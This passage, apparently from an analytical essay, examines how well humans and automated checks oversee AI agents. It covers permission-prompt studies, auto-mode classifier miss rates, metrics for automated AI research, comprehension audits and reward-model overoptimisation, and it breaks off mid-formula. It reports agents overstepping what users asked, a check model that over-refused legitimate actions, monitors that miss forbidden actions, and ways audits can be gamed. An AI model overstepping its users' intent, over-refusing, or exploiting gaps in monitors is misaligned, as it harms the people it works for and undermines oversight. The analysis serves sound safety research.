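Requiring approval from both the check and the user would have caught 943 commands in this study, compared with 937 for the check alone, raising detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands were also harder for people to recognise.

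One possible trigger stops the agent if users approve fewer than 90% of prompts, like the rule at the invented software company. It would not have fired in March or August, and the rise in approvals from 93% to 97% would have looked like a larger safety margin. A second trigger for the same agent stops it if reviewers catch fewer than half of planted commands. Based on the testers' results, this trigger would have stopped the agent at once, even if the company had measured only the early part of each session.

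### How far the result carries

The testers were paid and worked in an environment built for the study. They had no code of their own to lose, and some may have thought, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Programmers working on their own projects might be more careful, or they might be less careful because they don't expect anyone to evaluate them. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about 59%.

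The decline within sessions is harder to interpret. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who had seen 50 may have been less careful from the beginning. In that case, some of the fall from 17% to 5% would be due to differences between testers rather than repetition.

Anthropic was also justifying a product change. The article announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, and the study compared the new default with the old one. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate from the study for the testers or the check, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

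Its second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm includes deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those in which users approved actions by hand contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

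This is weaker evidence than the seeded test, because nobody assigned users to one mode or the other. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, meaning those that customers depend on. Users who follow that advice will do their riskiest work in Manual mode, where any mistake is more likely to count as serious. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. If it flags auto mode sessions more readily, the extra harmless sessions lower auto mode's percentage without preventing any harm. The grading model may also have missed some harms, and if it resembles the checking model, the two could easily miss the same ones. On the other hand, auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more opportunities to do damage.

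People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions that the task required 94.1% of the time.

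The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% likely arose because Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were ones participants should have rejected. Participants approved about 73% of actions overall. With the same habits and an assistant that overstepped once in 1,000 actions, they would have approved about 94%, a rise of 21 points with no change in how well anyone reviewed.

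Yan's results also complicate the idea that fewer prompts would make people more attentive. Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never", and so saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. When the assistant asked these participants about an action that went too far, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. The comparison isn't clean, because participants' own rules affected which prompts they saw, but it suggests that the number of prompts is only part of the problem. All the groups reported a high sense of control, so asking reviewers how much control they have would not have revealed the difference.

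### Rare targets, wandering minds and trusted advice

Much of the research on spotting rare problems comes from airports and hospitals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Older experiments on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for an occasional signal, found that people miss rare signals more often than common ones. Those signals appeared only briefly, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the person moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen, which may give users time to notice a problem.

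Making targets rare causes people to miss more of them, even when the image stays in place. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in one artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts the miss rate of untrained searchers at 40% or more when 10% or fewer of the images contain a target. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These figures make the testers' results less surprising, since a tester who had seen 50 harmless prompts had good reason to expect another harmless one.

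One proposed cause of missing rare targets is motor habit, as people who nearly always answer "nothing there" begin to give that answer too quickly. Another is drifting attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that wandering attention was the main reason for missing the rare ones. Habit, drifting attention and tiredness would all produce a decline in Anthropic's test, and the figures can't distinguish between them.

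*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find more of the rare targets in visual searches, including forcing them to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was giving searchers short bursts in which targets were common and telling them whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms. Because forcing slower responses didn't help, there is reason to doubt that a compulsory five-second delay before the approve button becomes active would achieve much. The comparison is limited, because finding a knife in a cluttered image is a different skill from understanding a line of code.

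Automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated system without enough independent checking, is a separate problem that can affect even an alert person. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference analysed data with an AI coding agent and made a policy recommendation. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

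In the trial, the agent's preference settled most of the decisions, although this doesn't show that people accept bad advice, because both options were defensible. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent, so their accounts would not have revealed its influence. A reviewer influenced in this way could write a thoughtful comment beside every approval, which would make a trigger that counted such comments an unreliable test of independent judgement.

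### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports run seeded tests during screeners' regular work through a system called threat image projection, in which software inserts pre-recorded pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes three purposes: making threats less rare, giving screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and measuring performance.

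Planted problems are attractive for a safety trigger because whoever plants them knows the right answer. The detection rate then doesn't depend on how often the agent really misbehaves, which nobody knows.

If planted threats make airport screeners more alert, the measured detection rate may overstate how well they would do without them. This matters a lot if a company tests its reviewers intensively for one week and then relies on the result for a year, but little if the planting never stops. Planting may also improve performance less than airports hope. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader already achieved.

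A company testing permission prompts could copy the safest feature of Anthropic's study by changing only the text that the user sees. It would also need to record false alarms, because reviewers who know that their detection rate controls the agent could raise that rate by rejecting anything unusual. A small team would need many planted commands to get a meaningful detection rate. Some should be subtler than an order to delete everything, since the agent's real mistakes often are.

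### When software does the approving

Anthropic responded to poor human review by reducing the amount of it. By December 2026, auto mode was the built-in default for new terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code. In this mode, an automated check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If the check blocks a command, Claude usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

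An approval rate based on the few remaining prompts would describe an unusual set of actions. The detection and false alarm rates of the check itself are now more useful, though they vary a great deal with the test. Anthropic's March article gives results for an earlier version. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic conceded in the article that the switch was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

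Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, obtained much worse results. They gave three coding agents routine jobs such as deleting old files or restarting services, and compared each action with a list of what the user was allowed to change. Claude Code's check approved 13 of the 24 actions that went outside those limits, a miss rate of 54%, and blocked 19 of 52 legitimate ones. The checks in Codex and Qwen Code missed 93% and 80%. No check's block rate differed significantly between forbidden and permitted actions.

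The result differs from Anthropic's 89% largely because the tests used different kinds of action. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands. In one of Yang's cases, a user asked the agent to remove old files in a certain range, and it proposed deleting some that belonged to a colleague, which nothing in the request ruled out. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, Claude Code's check missed 8% of the forbidden actions, compared with 67% in a repeat of the original test, and its false blocks fell from 42% to 2%.

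Part of human guidance has moved to the start of the job, when the user says what the agent may touch. An approval log doesn't show how well the user did this. People may also not want to set these limits. In Yan's experiment, participants who could set firm rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

Yang and colleagues also found a case where the detection rate was misleading. When they replaced the model behind Claude Code's check with a stronger one, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the stronger model had refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage of checking, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, which a trigger based only on the miss rate would not have detected.

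Counting blocks is no better than counting approvals. Anthropic's August article says that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that the check is effective. But if the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has roughly a 10% chance (1 − 0.996^26) of at least one false block. Gusto's figure could therefore arise even if the check stopped nothing dangerous. It could also come from a very useful check, and distinguishing the two would require examining the blocked actions and a sample of the allowed ones.

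People still have to judge a large amount of finished work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Those tools need seeded tests as well, because readers can't catch a planted fault that a summary leaves out.

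Anthropic's study of Manual mode can't show how well users review the prompts that remain. A user who has seen no prompts for hours may get one because the check has blocked three commands in a row. Problems should be much more common among these prompts than among the old ones, and the research on rare targets suggests that this would help users catch them. But the user may have lost track of what the agent was doing, so the detection rate could be well above 13.6% or below it.

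## Automated AI research: counting oversight and testing understanding

Most people use coding agents to build ordinary software, but the companies that make the agents also use them to develop the next generation of AI models. Agents now write training code, run experiments and analyse the results. This is the closest real counterpart to the self-improving AI that Yudkowsky imagined in 2001, whose programmers had to keep up with its growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026).

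Claude only partly resembles Yudkowsky's AI, which rewrote its own code as it ran, because Claude helps people train a successor. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in a 2026 account of its own research that no AI had yet designed its successor entirely by itself. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight."

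METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside estimate of the speed of growth. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. A trigger set at 1.5 times could therefore fire under one analysis of the evidence and not under another. It would also need a measure of human guidance to compare with the growth.

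### Fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Its main concern is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. A company with plenty of skilled reviewers can still have a large gap if it skips reviews to save money, or if its agents produce far more work than before. Faster progress can also widen the gap, because each decision has larger consequences.

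The paper proposes 14 metrics. Five mainly describe how much AI contributes and how fast it improves: AI scores on research tasks, comparisons of AI, human and mixed teams, gains in computing efficiency, how computing power is divided between activities, and computing's share of research spending. Three concern AI misbehaviour, including tests of whether a company's monitoring would catch an agent that sabotages experiments. The other six have more to do with the people.

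| Metric | What it counts | How it can mislead | Leads or lags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission lists | Actions the AI may take with and without human approval | The approval may be perfunctory, and exceptions easy to get | Leads: the rule changes before the AI acts on it |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Researchers' answers about AI's part in, say, starting a large training run | Staff may understate AI's role or fail to notice it | Roughly simultaneous, if staff answer at sign-off |
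| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including review of AI output | Hours don't show attention, or how much there was to review | Lags slightly |
| Staff views | Self-reported help from AI, including help with oversight | People misjudge their own productivity | Lags slightly |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers, by team | It can stay high while people check less | Lags |
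| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI outputs with defects, and time until discovery, by level of review | Defects that nobody finds don't count | Lags, sometimes by a long time |

The last column is inferred from when each number becomes available, because Chan and colleagues don't classify the metrics by timing. They warn that many of the 14 metrics record automation that has already happened, and that little time may remain to act once the figures look worrying.

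Time spent on review seems the most natural measure of guidance, but it should be divided by the amount of work the agents produce. If a researcher goes from 10 to 15 hours of review a week while the agents' output triples, a chart of oversight hours shows a 50% improvement even though each piece of work gets half as much review time.

The retrospectives come closest to measuring the target, but they are also among the hardest to run. A company would take AI-written code, analyses and training logs, record how closely people had reviewed each one, and track which turned out to have defects. But the recorded defect rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of defects that somebody finds. If 10% of outputs are defective and the company finds 60% of those, it records 6%. If the true rate rises to 15% and the company finds only 30% of the defects, it records 4.5%, which looks like an improvement.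 Recent work also appears to have fewer defects than it does, because some take time to surface. Comparing defect rates across levels of review can mislead too, since a sensible company reviews its riskiest work most closely and may therefore find the most defects there. An extra, thorough check of a random sample of ordinary outputs would avoid much of this distortion.

Surveys are cheap to run but provide weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a survey of staff about their use of the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the framing and detail of the questions, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Staff may also unintentionally underrate AI's part in a decision, like the causal-inference practitioners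 who repeated an agent's arguments without mentioning the agent.

None of the 14 comes with a value at which a company should stop. This is Bodkin and colleagues' main complaint, and they quote a researcher from a survey of 25 who doubted that anyone could supply one: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. Anthropic does have an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. It thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold but could not say for certain, even with extensive access to internal data.

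### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three kinds of such evidence: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

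Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, a figure that made headlines. A task counts as led if Claude completes most of it from a general request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". More than 90% of the work reached at least the next level down, at which AI collaborates.

Anthropic's own models did the rating, so how they judge who led a task could explain part of the rise, though probably not most of it, given its size. For a trigger, the definition matters more than the rater, because it assumes that supervision happens. A task would still count as led by Claude and supervised by a person if the supervisor approved everything unread, and Bodkin and colleagues observe that the definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. The 26% measures growth but doesn't show whether guidance kept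 up.

Anthropic's figures on code also measure growth, but rather poorly. According to The Decoder, more than 80% of the code entering the company's production codebase came from Claude, and in the second quarter of 2026 engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By comparison, METR's estimate for the pace of model improvement was about double.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa has discussed the eightfold figure using a simple bound that helps explain the discrepancy. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each finished piece of work needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, the other work would take as long as before, so output could at most double. An eightfold rise must mean that AI also sped up the other work, or that engineers now produce more code for the same result. A 2025 Redwood Research post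 favoured the second explanation, on the grounds that AI lets people easily generate "lots of very low value code". If so, counting lines of code has the same flaw as Yudkowsky's improvements counter, which did not measure how much each improvement mattered.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's work. This acts as an unplanned safety trigger, since the AI's changes have to wait until somebody reads them, but only while the company refuses to let unread changes through. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption at which people "steer by intent and monitor by exception", and placed Anthropic one step short of it.

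OpenAI has reported similar measures, including contributors' productivity, the pace of experiments and agents' success rates. It also reports how often people had to intervene, broken down by the estimated length of the task. Daniel Selsam, a researcher there, wrote in 2026 that "human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." This is one person's account, but measures of productivity and success rates would not have revealed the loss of ownership he describes.

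### Two explanations for a falling intervention rate

An intervention rate is the share of an agent's tasks in which a person steps in to correct or redirect it. Bodkin and colleagues consider it the closest proxy for understanding among the figures the two companies publish. Companies tend to present a lower rate as a sign that the agents perform better. In the invented figures below, the rate falls from 15% to 6% for two quite different reasons.

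| | At the start | Better AI | Weaker oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that need correcting | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| Share of those that people correct | 75% | 75% | 30% |
| Intervention rate | 15% | 6% | 6% |
| Tasks left with an error | 5% | 2% | 14% |

It isn't clear whether a trigger should slow the AI when interventions are frequent or when they are rare. A rule that slows it when interventions exceed 10% would fire when supervisors became more careful, while one that slows it when they drop below 10% would fire when the AI improved. Monitoring by exception makes this worse, because people who look only when an alarm goes off will intervene less, whatever the agents are doing.

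Even if the AI improves, the number of uncorrected errors can rise when the team runs more tasks. If the team goes from 100 tasks a month to 1,000, the number of tasks left with an error rises from 5 to 20 if the AI has improved, and from 5 to 140 if oversight has weakened. The later intervention rate is 6% in both cases, but there are at least four times as many uncorrected errors as at the start, although each one may matter less if the tasks have become smaller.

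A high rate isn't reassuring either. Someone who sees a test fail and tells the agent to try again has intervened without reading a line of code. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the rate can't distinguish this kind of iteration from a correction based on understanding.

Thoroughly rechecking tasks in which nobody intervened can distinguish the two explanations. In a random sample of 50, about one task would contain an error if the AI is better, and about seven if oversight is weaker. These figures assume that the second check catches every error, which it won't, but even a check that caught half would usually show a difference. Rechecking is much more work than counting interventions, and a company whose reviewers are already the bottleneck will be reluctant to do it.

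### Review comments in open-source AI projects

Outsiders can see reviews of open-source software, though not how closely Anthropic's staff read code. Bodkin and colleagues collected data on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations with notable AI work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before agents left traces in the data, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged (accepted) pull requests. To treat old and new changes alike, the study counted only what happened within eight weeks of submission.

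It identified AI use from labels that agents leave in the code's history, accounts belonging to agents, and the branch names that some tools create. By this measure, the share of changes involving AI rose from 3% in late 2025 to about 17% in the second quarter of 2026. The real share is higher, since many tools leave no trace. The median amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026.

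The share of changes that got a formal review from another person stayed nearly the same. Among changes with no detected AI use, it was about 77% in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. The rate was typically eight points lower for changes with detected AI use, but this gap disappears when the study weights projects by their number of contributors instead of their number of changes. Reviewers did write fewer comments. In early 2024, they wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines on the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.82 on changes without detected AI use and 1.44 on changes with it, or 46% and 36% of the earlier rate.

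Much of that fall comes from the changes getting longer. Dividing the study's totals by the number of reviewed changes shows that the average length of changes without detected AI use grew by about 65%, from about 366 lines in early 2024 to 603 in June 2026. Comments per change fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. Changes with detected AI use averaged 772 lines and 1.11 comments, so they got about as many comments as the others and have a lower rate per line only because they are longer.

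Whether longer changes need more comments depends on what the extra lines contain. The study counts every line, including files that a program generated or that developers copied from elsewhere, which a reviewer can reasonably skip. If the extra lines are new logic, the same number of comments suggests thinner review. Other possible innocent explanations are that the code is better, that an AI reviewer caught the obvious problems before a person looked, or that discussion moved to chat.

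The timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to agents. By October 2025, the study could trace AI in only about 3% of changes, yet the comment rate on changes without detected AI use had already fallen by 28%. Undetected AI may account for some of this drop, but the study has no data for the 18 months after March 2024, when much of the decline took place. Newer, less careful projects joining the sample don't explain the decline, because the comment rate also fell by about half among the 332 repositories active throughout.

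The new projects matter more for what the paper calls fleet operators, the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Among the repositories active throughout, the share reviewed was still 44%.

Bodkin and colleagues call the results "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems about right. Outside the fleet accounts, a trigger based on the share of changes reviewed would not have fired, while one based on comments per thousand lines would have, possibly just because the changes got longer. Bodkin and colleagues don't propose either trigger. They would use such figures to decide where to look more closely, and they say that stable figures are no evidence of good understanding.

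### Does using AI weaken understanding?

A person can stop reading code and still understand it, at least for a while. But experiments suggest that using AI erodes understanding itself. In 2026, Shen and Tamkin ran experiments with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, "without delivering significant efficiency gains on average". Because AI use was assigned at random, the result doesn't depend on weaker programmers choosing to rely on AI.

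Reading code and debugging are the abilities a reviewer of AI-written code needs. But the participants were beginners with this library, and a researcher who built a training system by hand before delegating its upkeep starts from a much stronger position. That advantage probably shrinks as agents rewrite the system and people who never worked on it by hand join the staff. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar irony of automation, that automating a job can weaken the skills people need to oversee the machine. An Anthropic employee quoted in one of the company's reports described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

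Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight requires a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, people would still approve and reject things, but their decisions would mean little. Lin and colleagues propose periodic checks in which people show what they understand without AI assistance. The institution would take corrective action if they fell short.

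A single threshold is probably too simple. Someone may know how a system's parts fit together but not what it does when a run crashes, and the level of understanding needed also depends on the damage an error could do. Still, an unaided check measures understanding in a way that approval counts and review hours don't. The proposal leaves open who would examine whom, on what work, and what would happen after a poor result.

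### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues try to fill those gaps with a "comprehension audit", an oral examination of the people responsible for a piece of research. Outside auditors would work inside the company for months, following its code changes, experiments and release plans. From these they would select "contributions" to examine, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They would choose some for their importance or because of warning signs, and ideally others at random. A contribution may contain hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, however much the AI did.

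They prepare by reading the code, design documents and results without telling the team, and may then decide that no meeting is necessary. Otherwise they give the team short notice of a meeting, which might last 90 minutes. The contributors can use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers. They explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. Because the audit tests what they understood when they approved the work, they must say if an answer relies on something they learned afterwards.

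They must thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the process they followed, but need only good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain a trained model's behaviour beyond what the field generally understands. At least one person in the room must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

The paper illustrates the method with an invented case drafted by Claude. A team has built a program that tests many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the program, and people reviewed every change. The team lead describes the design well. When asked what happens to a run that ends early, the lead says the program excludes it. A colleague checks the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs,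 so a run that ended early could outscore a completed one because of the filled-in scores. Nobody knows whether this has happened, but the team fails the test.

The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure, and one critical gap is enough to fail. A conditional pass gives a manager a deadline to fix a lesser gap. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use. An executive becomes responsible for the remedy, and the pause ends when the auditors have verified that the team understands the contribution. After repeated failures, or one in a critical system, the unit's right to release anything is suspended, affected releases are withdrawn and extra safeguards are added. The team can appeal, but the pause continues in the meantime. If the team never attends the audit, the contribution goes on hold as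 though it had failed.

This is a form of controlled ascent that improves on Yudkowsky's validation button in one way, since work resumes only when people can show that they have caught up. Its weakness is that contributions nobody audits go ahead regardless.

### Rehearsal and sampling

A team with two days' notice could game the audit by having an AI assistant explain the code and predict the questions. Follow-up questions make this harder, as in the invented case, where the gap appeared only after several good answers. Auditors would also look for records showing that the team understood the work at the time, but these are less useful than they sound because an agent can write a thoughtful design note along with the code.

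Rehearsal is less harmful here than with most measures. A team that crams until it can answer unexpected questions about its system understands the system, even if late, and may find the fault itself. Raising an approval rate doesn't take that effort. But cramming makes the auditors' statistics wrong. Auditors would conclude that teams generally understand their work, when only those that crammed for an audit do. Teams might also study all their work in case an audit comes. Bodkin and colleagues hope for this, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

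If a share f of contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f = 10%, 22 audits give a 90% chance. With f = 5%, reaching 90% takes 45 audits. If failures are independent, these numbers hardly depend on how many contributions the company produces, which helps when output is growing quickly. But the auditors also have to recognise failures, and if they spot only 70% of them, 22 audits at f = 10% give a chance of about 80%.

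Even if 22 random audits turn up no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 13% at the 95% confidence level. Random audits are also likely to miss a rare but dangerous contribution. If only one of the 2,000 contributions in a quarter is dangerous, the chance that 22 audits include it is 1.1%.

Predictable sampling is worse. Suppose one team in ten understands nothing it ships, but auditors always examine the other nine because those teams work on the most prominent releases. The auditors will find no failures, however many audits they do. Teams could also learn which warning signs attract auditors and add review comments to avoid being audited. Random selection protects against both problems, so it shouldn't be what a company cuts when auditors are short of time.

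### Independence and cost

Auditors who rely on a company for money or access have reason to be lenient. METR's work at Anthropic shows the reach and limits of a voluntary arrangement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it openly questioned whether the company had crossed its own threshold. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could only disclose the removal and describe what was missing, so readers have to trust its judgement on the points that matter most.

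Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by firms that the company doesn't choose. But in their design, the auditors only monitor compliance, while the company's engineering and research leaders, who have the most to lose from a late release, are responsible for carrying out a pause. The company's own safety framework would also define how many failures count as a pattern.

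The audits themselves would take relatively little time. A pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours of their time (about 45 per audit), and about 150 hours from the company's staff, not counting onboarding and the work of giving auditors access. At the same pace of two a week, the 90 audits needed for a 99% chance of finding a 5% failure rate would keep both auditors busy for most of a year. Researchers would have to spend more time than this understanding work they could otherwise just accept. The companies that automate most would have to spend the most extra time, and a rival without audits wouldn't have to spend any.

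No company has yet run even the pilot, and one of its criteria for success, that the two auditors agree on at least 90% of their ratings, is too easy to meet. If each auditor passed 95% of topics at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The paper acknowledges a more basic problem. If the pilot finds hardly any gaps, the results won't show whether the staff understand their work very well or the audit doesn't detect ignorance. The company could find out with a seeded test, in which some researchers spend an evening preparing with an AI assistant and then pose as the team behind a contribution they had never seen before, to see whether the auditors notice.

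### Understanding and catching errors

The audit is worthwhile as a safety trigger only if people who understand a system are better at catching its faults. Understanding must help to some extent, because the team in the invented case couldn't have noticed failed runs winning the competition while it believed that the program excluded them. But effective oversight also requires attention. Many of the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's permission study could probably have explained those commands to an examiner, but they weren't paying enough attention when they approved them. An oral examination makes people pay attention for 90 minutes, but it doesn't prevent approval fatigue during the rest of the week.

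The grading rules explicitly allow some errors. In a second invented case, an engineer gets an odd test result, reruns the test on another machine with a different random seed, and reports the second result. The reasoning is bad, because a normal result on the second run doesn't show that the first was a fluke. The team still passes because it can explain what it did. Bodkin and colleagues want a failing grade to indicate only lost understanding, and want teams to feel safe admitting mistakes. This makes the grade a more specific measure of understanding, but a team can pass even if its safety result is wrong.

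The exemption for the inner workings of models limits the audit further. A team might explain perfectly how it chose its training data without knowing that the data taught the model to hide its mistakes. In AI research the finished product is a model, and its inner workings may be what most needs oversight. Still, it would be unreasonable to require teams to explain them, because nobody can yet fully explain why a large model behaves as it does.

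The planned pilot would test whether figures such as the number of review comments predict gaps in understanding, but not whether teams with fewer gaps catch more errors. To test that, a company could plant faults in the agents' work before the audits begin and compare each team's detection rate with its later grade.

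## Human approval as a training target

In the earlier cases, engineers, programmers and researchers approved an AI's work in order to control it. AI companies also use human approval to train models. They ask people to rate a language model's answers, then train the model to give answers people are likely to rate highly. After that, a high rating is weaker evidence of a good answer, because training has reinforced whatever raises ratings, whether or not it improves the answers.

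### From ratings to a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers use a few thousand or more of these choices to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a score for any answer. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the standard formula. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

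P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If the reward model scores response A one point higher than response B, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody reads most of these answers. To stop the model from drifting too far from where it started, developers usually subtract a penalty, so the algorithm maximizes

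r(answer) − λ × log(P_new / P_old),

where P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give that answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of this logarithm over the trained model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. If every answer the trained model gives is ten times as likely as it used to be, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

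A reward model's score can differ from an answer's quality because the model may mispredict what people would choose, or because people may choose the worse answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers not to rely on a high reward-model score and to test the finished system with held-out human judgements, among other checks. These judgements can expose the reward model's mispredictions, but they help much less if the people themselves are wrong.

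### The gold-model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as training pushes harder on a reward model. Human ratings for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

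They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured the amount of optimization by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-n the divergence is simply log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold scores followed two formulas:

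best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

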